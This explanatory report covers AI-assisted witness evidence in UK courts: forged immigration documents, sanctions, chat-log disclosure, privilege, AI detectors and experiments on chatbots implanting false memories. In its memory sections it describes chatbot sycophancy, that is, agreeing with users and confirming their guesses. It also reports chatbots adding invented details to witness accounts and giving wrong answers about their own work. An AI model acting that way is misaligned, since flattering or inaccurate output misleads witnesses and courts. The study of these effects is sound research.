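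The appeals concerned the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets certain European citizens and their relatives stay in the UK after Brexit. The appellants typically claimed to be relatives of a European living there. The tribunal examined authentic-looking bank statements, money transfer records, residence cards, birth and death certificates, and emails, and found that they were not genuine. It dismissed the appeals.

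Documents provide most of the evidence in immigration cases that depend on family ties. A birth certificate can prove that two people are related, and bank transfers can suggest that one supported the other. The events happened abroad, often years ago, and the people who could confirm them may benefit from the outcome. Judges decide some appeals entirely on the papers, without meeting the appellant.

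Checking a foreign certificate means asking the authority that supposedly issued it. In *UI-2025-001915 & UI-2025-001918*, two earlier Upper Tribunal appeals, the Home Office sent birth certificates to the registry in Accra, Ghana. An official there checked one, stamped a copy "not traced" and assessed it as fraudulent. In *UI-2025-002357*, the only evidence from the enquiries about another certificate was the same stamp. The Upper Tribunal held that the stamp was not direct evidence that the registrar had found the certificate to be forged. An entry might be missing because the certificate is forged or because the register is badly kept.

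Even this check can happen only if the Home Office sees the document. The Upper Tribunal's greatest concern was that appellants kept evidence from the Home Office, often by producing it just before a hearing or a decision on the papers. First-tier judges often allowed appeals without realising that the Home Office had never received the evidence. When the Upper Tribunal told appellants to attend and answer allegations of forgery, they often asked to postpone or withdraw.

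Rose reports no finding that AI produced the documents, and the warning should not be read as one. The tribunal said that suspected use of a generative tool is not by itself an indication of fraud, and that people without lawyers could benefit from using AI properly. Forgers have also worked without AI. In *UI-2024-001665*, an appeal involving disputed birth certificates and Pakistani court papers, a judge found that the sponsors in a significant number of similar appeals all gave the same address in Motherwell, Scotland.

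AI could still make false documents harder to detect by removing the clues that judges have relied on. Legal Futures' *Law firm in dock for running cases using "fraudulent" documents* describes five Bangladeshi clients of one London firm who used materially similar false documents, probably obtained with the help of the same consultancy. Forgeries made from one template share such similarities, but a generative tool could easily give every client a different bank, layout and history.

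It would not hide everything. The Upper Tribunal noticed that unconnected appellants had used the same email addresses, many of them nothing like the appellants' names. Tribunal staff can search for shared addresses, and the Home Office can ask a bank or registry about a record, however convincing it looks. "Existential" is probably too strong while those checks happen, but it is closer to the truth for an appeal that a judge decides without a hearing, on evidence the Home Office has never seen.

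### Reduced weight, striking out and costs

In the employment cases, judges dealt with AI-worded statements mainly by considering how much weight to give them. This flexible approach means an honest witness can still win despite a clumsy statement. Because it also lets careless witnesses off lightly, courts have stronger measures.

A court can strike out all or part of a document. In *Bandla v SRA* (2025), a former solicitor cited fake authorities in his grounds of appeal and denied that they came from AI. Mr Justice Fordham struck out the grounds as an abuse of process without deciding whether AI was the source, according to Kingsley Napley. A judge could likewise act on a false witness statement without proof of which tool had produced it. However, the judge would have more reason to hesitate than with a fake precedent, which is worthless, because a statement with one invented detail may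 also contain a true account of a real injury.

*Ayinde*, the High Court's 2025 warning to lawyers, is the leading authority on sanctions for lawyers who fail to check AI-generated material. The judgment covered two cases. In one, witness statements cited invented authorities that came from the client's own research. His solicitor had not checked the research, and the court did not accept trust in the client as an excuse. The other case led to referrals to the lawyers' regulators and a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay costs caused by their own improper or negligent conduct. The court decided against contempt proceedings.

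A lawyer who signs a statement of truth on a document without properly checking it is open to stronger criticism. In April 2026, the County Court at Dudley dealt with a case about false citations in which a solicitor had done this with grounds of appeal. The judge said that the signature made criticism of him "all the more valid". The firm's director then apologised in a witness statement that used an outdated version of the statement of truth, which the judge said "does raise an eyebrow".

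A person who signs an ordinary statement of truth does not confirm that anyone has checked the facts. In *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026), after finding errors in AI-assisted case summaries, a tax tribunal ordered that one litigant's next written argument include a statement of truth confirming that each statement of fact, case summary and reference had been checked, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A judge who suspects that a witness has not read a chatbot's draft could make a similar order.

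### Contempt and honest belief

The most serious civil sanction is for contempt of court, and witnesses acknowledge that risk when they sign a statement of truth. A judge can imprison someone for up to two years for making a false statement without an honest belief in its truth. The accuser normally needs the court's permission to bring the case and must prove it to the criminal standard, which means the judge must be sure.

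A witness is not in contempt of court for making a false statement that they honestly believe. Suppose a woman claiming compensation for a fall asks a chatbot to tidy her statement, and the chatbot adds that the floor was wet. If she reads the draft and wrongly comes to believe it, she has given false evidence but is not in contempt. She is in contempt if she knows the floor was dry and signs the statement to win the case.

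A witness who signs an AI-written statement without reading it is a harder case. She might say she trusted the software and assumed everything in the statement was true. Courts have treated indifference to the truth as incompatible with honest belief, so she could be in contempt if she did not care what the chatbot had written. Carelessness alone is not enough, and without the chat log or an admission, it would be difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she was indifferent rather than careless.

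A social worker who approves a false AI summary after a quick look would almost certainly have an honest belief in it. Contempt is also of little use in cases like *AA*, where YR's letter had no statement of truth. The judge could at least question YR about ChatGPT because he gave evidence in person, but an appellant who submits a forged bank statement for a decision on the papers may never be questioned.

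## How the use of AI was discovered

Courts obtained chat logs and admissions of AI use in 2026, but rarely because anyone had set out to look for AI. Its use came to light when a barrister asked a question, a phone made a noise, or a judge ordered a search for something else. The table compares six routes to discovery.

| Route | Example | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered prompts | *Gibson* | What the user asked for, and often why | Use of another account; whether the witness approved the result |
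| Phone download ordered for another reason | *FGD* | That suggested answers reached the witness | Deleted chats, other devices, and prompts the user didn't save |
| Judge noticing advocacy in a factual statement | *Gibson* | That the text argues as well as reports | Who or what wrote it; AI text in a restrained style |
| Something seen or heard in court | *Oneta* | That the witness was getting help while giving evidence | What the helper said; silent devices; earlier rehearsal |
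| Admission | *Humphrey*, *AA* | That the witness used a chatbot | Any use the witness plays down or conceals |
| Comparison with an earlier recording | *FGD*, *Gibson* | Which facts the witness had already reported | Whether a new detail came from memory or from a chatbot |

Prompts are the strongest of these because they record what the user wanted, as they did in *Gibson*. Dolan and Hill quote the officer's prompts but do not explain how they were recovered.

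Style is much weaker evidence. Dolan and Hill list typical features of the AI-written submissions that lawyers now see, including great length, repetition of one point in slightly different words, and trivial matters presented as major ones. But people wrote like this before chatbots existed, and a chatbot's plain account of a car accident might have none of these features.

A judge in Christchurch, New Zealand, used chatbots to check letters of remorse from a woman awaiting sentence for arson. The chatbots produced letters that matched hers almost word for word, and she later admitted that AI had helped her, according to LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT*. The judge said that using AI "undermines the sentiments" of an apology and took only 5% off her sentence for remorse. This test works on generic text but would rarely work on a witness statement, because nobody could reproduce the output without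 knowing which details the witness had typed in.

Barristers can also ask witnesses whether they used AI. Simmons & Simmons expect cross-examiners to raise AI when a witness is performing well, as some already raise witness familiarisation. An answer is most useful if it comes while the tribunal can still hear the witness again, as it did in *Kaloudi Tsikni*, according to didlaw's *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement invalidate* (2025).

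Witnesses who admit to using AI tend to admit only to harmless help, such as translation or layout. In *Godwin v Godwin*, a High Court case from April 2026 about what should happen to a dead person's body, the defendant and his former wife had prepared their statements with what they called a "digital assistant", which turned out to be ChatGPT. They said that they had written the first drafts themselves in Word and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation, according to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*.

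The judge was not satisfied with this explanation. People do not normally call an AI tool a "digital assistant" in conversation, and two technically sophisticated witnesses had no compelling reason to use ChatGPT when an ordinary spell-checker would have done. More importantly, the original drafts were missing, so nobody could check what ChatGPT had changed. The judge could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words and treated their evidence with caution. Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements* notes that such uncertainty affects how a court considers evidence. The witnesses may well have been telling the truth about the spelling, but they could not show it without the Word files.

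### What records a chatbot leaves

The fullest record is normally the chat history in the user's account, which contains the prompts and replies in order. The chatbot company also stores the conversation on its servers, and an employer that supplies the account may keep an audit log. The user's phone or computer may hold copied text, screenshots or downloaded files, which often preserve the chatbot's answer without the question. The documents in *FGD* were incomplete in this way. The 59 pages of chat that Judge Mullen read contained both the prompts and the replies, and showed that the tool's errors began almost immediately, as the Law Gazette reports.

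A Word file can also record its author's name, when it was created and last saved, and the total editing time. If a 12-page statement shows four minutes of editing, someone probably pasted in the text, but it might have come from the witness's own notes. Converting the file to a PDF can also remove much of this metadata. Version history in an online document is more useful because it can show how the wording changed, such as when a hesitant sentence was rewritten as a confident one.

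Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a passage is no substitute for any of these records. A chatbot usually cannot see other people's conversations, but it will give a plausible answer anyway. It can be wrong about its own work even within a single conversation, as it was in Judge Mullen's case.

Work accounts are the easiest to investigate. Kent Police (2026) describe their arrangements in a procedure for officers who use Copilot:

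- Officers can look back at their own chats for 60 days.
- The force keeps the history of their prompts for as long as it keeps their emails.
- Authorised staff can read the prompts through Purview, Microsoft's auditing software, if they have a business reason such as a misconduct investigation.
- When an officer attaches a document for Copilot to review, the system saves a copy in a folder in the officer's online storage.

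If an officer uploaded a victim's interview, this system would therefore keep both the interview and the instructions. An investigator could compare them with the finished statement to see what had changed. The procedure also warns officers that the force may have to disclose Copilot data in criminal or civil proceedings. The system would not record an officer's use of a free chatbot on a personal phone.

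Users with personal accounts can usually delete their chat history. OpenAI's stated policy has been to erase deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. Criminal trials often take place years after the complaint, so a deleted conversation may be gone long before anyone thinks to ask for it.

### Getting the records in a civil case

Under Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party giving standard disclosure must list the documents in its control that it relies on or that help or harm either side's case. Electronic files and their metadata count as documents. The Business and Property Courts have a separate disclosure regime, which expressly requires a party to preserve relevant documents once it knows that it may become involved in litigation. If a party deletes a chat after that point, the judge may infer that the chat contained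 something damaging.

Many witnesses are not parties, so their chatbot conversations may be outside either side's control. The court can order a non-party to disclose documents if they are likely to support the applicant's case or damage another party's, and if disclosure is necessary to deal with the case fairly or save costs. An applicant who only suspects that a fluent witness used ChatGPT would struggle to meet that test. A leftover chatbot sentence, like the one in YR's letter in *AA*, would make the application much stronger.

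The largest obstacle is legal professional privilege, which lets a party withhold confidential communications with a lawyer and confidential material prepared mainly for litigation. It normally covers drafts of a witness statement, so the other side often has no right to see the documents that could best show how a chatbot changed an account. A party can choose to reveal them, and in *Godwin* that might have rescued the evidence.

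Privilege requires confidentiality, and lawyers disagree about whether a conversation with a chatbot is confidential. Simmons & Simmons say that exchanges with a public AI tool cannot be privileged and may have to be disclosed. The Upper Tribunal took a similar view of files that lawyers upload to such tools in a November 2025 judgment, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools*. On that reasoning, a solicitor who pasted a client's draft statement into a free chatbot could lose the right to withhold it.

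Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege* explains that the tribunal distinguished such tools from enterprise versions, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose contracts protect confidentiality. "Open source" is a misleading name for the risky group, because it means that anyone can use the code, and a person can run an open-source model on a laptop without sending text to anyone. The risk depends on whether the provider may keep the text, read it or train on it.

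One reasonable argument against the strict view is that people send confidential drafts through commercial email services all the time, and nobody thinks they have published them. A litigant who pays for a chatbot and switches off training has arguably done much the same. English courts have not yet settled the point. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026) reproduces a speech on it by Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court.

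American courts, whose rulings do not bind English courts, have reached different results. In *Heppner*, a New York court rejected a defendant's attempt to withhold AI-generated material, partly because consumer chatbots put confidentiality at risk. DAC Beachcroft point out that the court did not hold that using a chatbot always forfeits privilege. In June 2026, New York state judge Rhonda Fischer blocked a demand for someone's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and preparation for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

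A federal judge in Connecticut was more willing to order disclosure when the person who had used AI was an expert witness. He told an environmental group suing Shell to hand over the prompts Naomi Oreskes had used in preparing her report, because they were part of her method and the other side is entitled to examine an expert's method. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first of its kind in a federal court, but the court has suspended it while the group objects. The reasoning does not apply as easily to a witness of fact, whose evidence is supposed to come from memory.

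In England, privilege does not cover communications made to further a fraud, so a claimant who asked a chatbot to invent an injury could not claim privilege over the chat. However, the other side would first need some evidence of the fraud, which might itself be in the chat.

### Criminal cases and searches of complainants' phones

In a criminal case the police must keep relevant material and follow all reasonable lines of enquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. The prosecution's duty of disclosure could well cover a complainant's rehearsal with a chatbot. Litigation privilege would probably not protect it, because the complainant is a witness and not a party.

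If the chat is no longer on the phone, the provider may still have it, often in the United States. An agreement between the UK and the US lets British investigators of serious crime obtain some data directly from American companies under a court order. Defence lawyers cannot apply for such an order themselves and must persuade the police or prosecutors to do so, which is difficult if they can't say what the chat contains or whether it existed.

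The main authority on searching complainants' phones is *R v Bater-James* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal rejected any presumption that investigators should inspect or download a complainant's phone. They need a proper reason to think that it holds relevant material, and a bare possibility is not enough. They should then use the least intrusive method that will work:

1. They consider whether they can get the information elsewhere, for example from the suspect's phone.
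2. If not, they consider looking only at a particular set of messages and taking screenshots, without keeping the phone.
3. If they need to copy more, they limit the search with dates and search terms where possible, and return the phone promptly.

Parliament later put similar limits into the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022. When investigators use the Act to extract information from a phone that a witness has handed over voluntarily, they must be satisfied that doing so is necessary and proportionate.

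These limits still allow officers to search for AI rehearsal. An officer could ask a complainant whether they had discussed their evidence with a chatbot. If so, they could open the chat history together and save only the conversations about the case. The widespread use of chatbots would hardly justify searching every complainant's chats, just as the popularity of text messages doesn't justify reading everyone's texts.

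The search in *FGD* was much wider. The complainant had taken the screenshots to show where they were at a particular time that evening, but the defence wanted to see everything on the phone, and the recorder agreed. When the Court of Appeal asked why, counsel cited concerns about the police's handling of phone evidence and the complainant's late, piecemeal selection of material. The judges remained uneasy about such a "broad and intrusive" order but acknowledged that it had produced highly relevant documents.

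A narrower order would very likely have missed the AI documents. The dispute was about where the complainant was on one night, so a proportionate search would have covered location data and messages from around that date. The AI documents dated from long afterwards. Courts that follow *Bater-James* properly will therefore accidentally discover fewer cases of rehearsal, unless somebody asks about AI directly. That is a drawback, but routinely downloading whole phones would expose complainants' medical, sexual and family lives to catch a problem that may not exist in most cases.

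The judges also warned that complainants who use AI may bring a more intrusive investigation on themselves. The warning is fair, but it gives a nervous complainant a reason to delete the AI chat. Under *Bater-James*, a case does not automatically end because a complainant deletes material or refuses to hand over a phone. The court considers the reasons and whether cross-examination and directions to the jury can still make the trial fair. But a jury told only that a complainant had deleted a conversation would have to guess what it contained.

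### Software that claims to detect AI-written text

When records are missing, a lawyer might paste a suspicious statement into an AI detector. Older detectors mostly measure how predictable the text is, using a language model to calculate how likely each word was, given the words before it. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so very predictable text gets a high score. Newer detectors are usually classifiers, trained on large collections of human and AI writing to learn patterns that separate the two. Both kinds produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

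The best detectors are now good at telling entirely human text from entirely AI-generated text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on material such as news articles, reviews and CVs. The strongest, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero on medium-length and long passages. The open-source detector did far worse, so a lawyer's choice of detector would matter a great deal. The study did not test witness statements, which are unusual because police officers and solicitors rely on stock phrases and standard layouts. These habits could make their honest work look predictable.

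Detectors have more difficulty with edited text, which is what courts mostly encounter. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested detectors on human writing that language models had polished to different degrees. The detectors often flagged minimally polished text as AI-generated and had difficulty distinguishing light editing from heavy editing, the distinction that mattered in *Godwin*. A detector might have flagged the statements even if ChatGPT had only corrected the spelling and grammar, so the judge could not have learned from a flag whether the witnesses' meaning had changed.

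People writing in a second language are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged by AI detectors, because they may use a smaller range of words and simpler sentences. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language test. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the test essays sound more native, the error rate fell to about 12%. Those detectors are now old, so these figures should not be applied to the best current ones, but a court would need evidence that the detector used in its case had overcome the problem. Asylum appellants and many employment claimants would be most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

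Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about many of the people it flags. If 100 of 1,000 witness statements are AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 135 statements, 45 of them wrongly.

| | AI-written | Not AI-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

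The detector flags 135 statements, of which 45, or one in three, are human-written. This share is much higher than the detector's 5% error rate because that rate applies to the 900 human-written statements, which greatly outnumber the AI-written ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 statements were AI-written, the same detector would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

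A detector may also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. In the first example, 200 of the 900 honest witnesses might be writing in their second language. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of them (40 people) and 5% of the other 700 (35 people), second-language writers would be 22% of the honest witnesses but 53% of those wrongly flagged.

No published UK ruling appears to have decided whether an AI detector's score can prove that a witness statement came from a chatbot. A party who wanted to rely on such a score in a civil case would probably need permission to call an expert, who could explain how the detector works and how often it fails on similar documents. In criminal cases, judges assessing expert evidence consider, among other things, whether the expert has allowed for a test's margin of uncertainty. That assessment would be difficult if the detector's developer kept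 its training data and method secret.

The expert would also have to explain what the score is meant to prove. Even if a detector correctly flags a statement as worded by AI, the facts in it may still be true. A detector also cannot identify testimony rehearsed with AI, because the witness speaks in their own words in court. A lawyer could more sensibly use a high score as a reason to ask the witness how they prepared the statement and whether they still have the first draft.

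## What AI assistance does to memory and to the weighing of testimony

A witness can honestly answer every question about their use of a chatbot without knowing how it affected their evidence. AI assistance can change what the witness remembers, so that they sincerely describe something that did not happen. It can also change how their account looks to a judge or jury without affecting their memory. A solicitor can correct an over-polished statement by going back to the first interview, but an altered memory is harder to correct because the witness will repeat the mistake in their own words.

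### Memory and litigation before chatbots

English judges had already recognised that litigation changes memories. Leggatt (2013), in *Evidence based on recollection*, a passage of his High Court judgment in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, wrote that people think their memories are more accurate than they are. Baker (2021), in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, quotes Leggatt's view that preparing for a civil trial causes "considerable interference with memory".

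*Gestmin SGPS SA v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another* describes how preparing a witness statement can alter memory. The statement may go through several drafts, and the witness looks at documents that include legal argument and papers they never saw at the time. Months later, they reread all this before giving evidence. Leggatt thought this process fixed the statement's contents in the witness's mind, "whether they be true or false", and led the witness increasingly to remember the written material instead of the events.

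In *Judging Truth from Memory*, a speech on the science of memory, Lord Justice Popplewell explains that a document can bring back something the witness had forgotten, or fill the gap with somebody else's information. Either way, the witness will honestly believe the result. Retelling can also replace the original memory with the latest version of the story. Popplewell had told an anecdote about a shipping case for 40 years, and when he reread the law report he found that he had some of the details wrong.

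Popplewell thinks memory is generally very accurate, and points out that even a note made soon after a meeting can record a misunderstanding. Leggatt was more sceptical of memory, and advised judges in commercial cases to place "little if any reliance" on recollections of meetings and conversations. Popplewell's more cautious view is useful in AI cases too, because a witness who has used a chatbot may have a false memory of one detail and a sound memory of everything else.

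### Experiments on chatbots and false memories

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, ran an early experiment that Proctor now cites in its warning to lawyers. They showed 200 people a silent CCTV film of an armed robbery in a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, they divided them at random into four groups of 50:

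- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The second group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.
- The third group answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script.
- The fourth group answered them from a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on the answers.

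Everyone then took a memory test, and 194 of them took it again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that each group accepted.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are shares of the false details, not of the participants. On the first day, participants in the GPT-4 group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details.

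The scripted chatbot did not distort memory significantly more than the form, so the chat format alone seems to have mattered little. GPT-4's comments made a clearer difference. The researchers had instructed it to endorse the false details and to contradict people who doubted them. When one participant was unsure whether any robber had a tattoo, GPT-4 replied that this did not match the records. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo, though none of the robbers had one.

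The GPT-4 group accepted more than three times as many false details as the control group on the first day, but less than twice as many a week later, because the control group's errors had nearly doubled. The first memory test may have contributed to that rise, since its questions about the tattoo and the other false details went to the control group as well.

Chan and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group. However, some of that difference reflects how many people accepted a false detail rather than how sure they were of it. Anyone who accepted a false detail scored at least 1 for confidence, yet the control group averaged 0.475, so the average must include zeros for people who accepted none.

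#### Later studies

The newer studies extend this experiment. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, added an honest chatbot for comparison. In the study, 180 people read a news article and then read a summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. The summaries and chatbots were either honest or misleading. The misleading chatbot produced more false recollections than the honest chatbot or any other condition, which suggests that the false content caused the harm, rather than the conversation itself.

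*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that, among participants who had dealt with an AI, those who talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident, roughly the opposite of the 2024 result. The study tested immediate memory of an article, which is quite different from testimony about an assault.

In the United States, software can already draft a report from an officer's body-worn camera audio, according to Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) examines a situation closer to police work. In the study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained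 errors. The errors impaired participants' memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

The researchers also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-worn camera footage. They call these "largely effective" in the journal abstract but describe the protection as partial in their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Most witnesses have no such footage. A victim who checks a chatbot's draft can compare it only with their own memory, which the draft may be changing.

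A weakness of all these experiments is that participants may repeat a false detail because it seems to be the expected answer. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, tested this with a video of a car accident and misleading statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Having participants bet points on their answers, which gave them a reason to report what they really remembered, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The pressure to agree was probably stronger in the 2024 experiment, because the researchers introduced the software as a police chatbot. Some participants may have deferred to it without forming any false memory. A witness who does this still gives false evidence, but has a better chance of correcting it under questioning than one with a false memory.

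### How close the laboratory is to a witness asking for help

Chan and colleagues designed their chatbot to plant false details and back them up with a pretended police file. A witness who opens ChatGPT the night before a hearing brings their own account, and the software has no instruction to mislead them. The 36% figure therefore does not estimate how often real witnesses acquire false memories from chatbots.

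The endorsements are more realistic, because chatbots tend to agree with users and praise them instead of correcting them, which is called sycophancy. Proctor warns that a witness who asks whether their account stands up will be told that it does. The chatbot in *FGD* offered to show the complainant how strong and consistent their account was. With a sycophantic chatbot, the false detail would usually start as the witness's own guess or as something the software added to complete the story, and the chatbot's approval would then make it feel confirmed.

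In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied the closest situation to this one. They showed 28 people a silent 36-second film of a robbery and had them write a witness statement with GPT-4, using it however they liked. Thirteen used the ordinary chatbot, and the other 15 used a version instructed to ask open questions and avoid leading ones, based on guidance for interviewing eyewitnesses. About an hour later, both groups scored just over 24 out of 50 on a test of the facts.

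That result can't show whether GPT-4 harmed anybody's memory, because every participant used it and nobody took a test beforehand. The interviews are more informative. Participants noticed when the ordinary chatbot added sounds to a film that had none. They were much less sure when it got the number of people or the colour of someone's clothes wrong, and tended to blame their own memories. One participant said they did not know how to correct a detail because they weren't certain of it themselves. Witnesses are therefore likely to catch absurd additions but miss plausible ones, which a court is also likely to believe.

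The ordinary chatbot also asked one participant whether an accomplice had acted as a lookout. Nobody had told it to mislead, but its question resembles those psychologists use to create false memories. Even the careful version had the side effect of removing a participant's expression of doubt. The participant first thought of writing that possibly a person fell, but after the chatbot's questions wrote that "a person wearing black pants fell". The colour may well have been right, but the statement no longer showed that the participant had been unsure about the fall.

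Participants who used the ordinary chatbot judged the intruder more harshly, which would matter if real witnesses were affected the same way. With 28 participants and several attitudes measured, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other features of real cases could make witnesses more vulnerable than the participants in these experiments. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 years of misinformation research, reports that people accept false details more readily after a long delay and after repeated exposure. Criminal witnesses often wait years for a trial. Most studies also find that people who were drunk during an event are more open to later suggestions about it, though one pooled analysis found no significant increase in inaccurate details. The complainant in *FGD* had taken alcohol and drugs that night and used AI long afterwards. These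 facts do not show that the complainant's memory changed, but they are a reason to value the early interview.

#### When a chatbot helps

Software can also protect a memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested a chatbot that asked simple set questions modelled on the police's procedure for a first account. Ninety people saw a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third answered the chatbot's questions, a third answered a human interviewer's, and a third gave no account. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for the human-interviewer group and 38 for the group with no early account. The chatbot group did not make significantly more errors than the group with no early account.

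ChatCharlie collected answers while the event was fresh and added no story of its own, whereas the complainant in *FGD* received a narrative and suggested answers long after the night in question. The fact that a witness used AI is therefore little evidence that it damaged their memory, and a court should find out when they used the chatbot and what its responses contained.

#### Forgetting which parts came from the chatbot

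A witness may be unable to answer the second of those questions. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each, using a chatbot for some and working alone for others. A week later, the researchers asked them where each idea had come from. The odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were 95% lower when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence than when the participant had done both alone. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

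The experiment used ideas about plastic waste rather than memories of a crime, and a witness can compare the chatbot's suggestions with a real event. But careful witnesses might produce the hardest combination in the experiment if they put a chatbot's suggestions in their own words to keep the statement authentic. The study gives some support to the defence's argument in *FGD* that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's evidence from the AI's. It also suggests that a judge should not treat a vague answer about who wrote what as a sign of dishonesty.

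Loftus and colleagues cite an analysis of many experiments in which warning people after they had encountered false information reduced its effect by nearly half, although the results varied widely. Warnings about specific details worked better than general ones. A solicitor who finds a doubtful passage in a client's AI-assisted draft could therefore do more good by warning the client about that passage than by saying that chatbots make mistakes.

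### What makes an account convincing

Judges and jurors can't inspect a witness's memory, so they rely on signs such as detail, consistency, fluency and whether the words sound like the witness's own. People are poor at detecting lies from such signs. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled more than 200 studies and found that people told truth from lies correctly about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Honest mistakes are at least as hard to detect, since a witness who believes a false memory has nothing to hide. Popplewell thinks honest mistakes far outnumber lies in commercial cases.

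Detail persuades people more than it should. In experiments published in 1989, Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus found that trivial details could make mock jurors more inclined to believe an eyewitness. Yet Loftus and colleagues note in their review that false memories sometimes contain the same kind of detail. A chatbot can supply as much detail as the user wants. Detail is still valuable if somebody can check it, for example against a receipt or a bus timetable, and false details of that sort are risky for the witness to add.

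Consistency between a witness's accounts is also a less reliable sign of accuracy than it seems. Lawyers often attack a witness for mentioning something in court that they left out of their first account. In Dando and Adam's experiment, people gave the chatbot an average of 37 correct details ten minutes after the event and 57 in a longer interview a week later, so many of the details they added must have been true. About 89% of what they said in the later interview was accurate. If a witness uploads their earlier statements, a chatbot can remove differences between them and the new one, which would then look more reliable than an honest account often does.

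Agreement between several witnesses can mislead in the same way. Popplewell warns against counting heads when five witnesses on one side contradict one on the other, because a single document may have influenced all five. Proctor points out that an AI tool that drafts statements for several witnesses may harmonise them, and that an assistant such as Copilot, which can often see everything on a lawyer's account, might carry traces of one witness's emailed statement into another's, perhaps without the lawyer knowing. Agreement with a source that neither the witnesses nor the software had seen, such as CCTV footage that emerges later, is much better evidence.

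Of the signs used to judge testimony, fluency and confidence are the ones AI help is most likely to inflate. Deneys' *Evidence witness testimony and a caution UK* quotes a passage in which Leggatt calls it a fallacy to treat a recollection as reliable because the witness is honest and confident. Popplewell adds that repeated rehearsal makes people more confident in their mistaken memories as well as their accurate ones. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people who felt they had a clear grasp of the event scored better on the facts only if they had used the version of GPT-4 that followed interview guidance. Among those who used the ordinary chatbot, a feeling of clarity was associated with trust in the chatbot's output. The groups were tiny, so these findings are only suggestive.

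Readers mainly notice clumsy imitations of a witness's own phrasing, even though phrasing should be harder to fake. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants rejected GPT-4's version of events as "dramatized" and "like a script", and the judges in *Gibson* recognised advocacy when they read it. But Zindulka and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that people identify AI-generated text at close to chance level, particularly if they rarely use AI. A user can also ask the AI for short sentences, local expressions and a little hesitation.

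Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would help courts most, in which judges or mock jurors read the same testimony in a witness's own words and in a chatbot's. Readers may find the chatbot's smoother version more credible if they don't know AI was used. If they do know, they may distrust even the parts that are true, as the judge in *Godwin* came close to doing.

### One sentence before and after a chatbot

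Suppose a woman sees the end of an incident outside a pub. In a recorded police interview she says:

> I heard a bang, and when I looked round he was on the ground and the tall one was standing over him.

Before the trial she asks a chatbot to make her account clearer and stronger. It produces this:

> I heard a loud bang as the taller man knocked him to the ground and stood over him.

In the chatbot's version, she witnessed an assault. In the interview, she described seeing only what came afterwards, so the man on the ground could have slipped and the tall man could have come over to help. The chatbot also dropped "when I looked round", the words that show she was not watching when he fell.

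The second sentence is more convincing because it explains the bang, puts the events in order and leaves no gap for a juror to wonder about. The woman might approve it without noticing the change, since she probably assumed from the start that the tall man had hit him.

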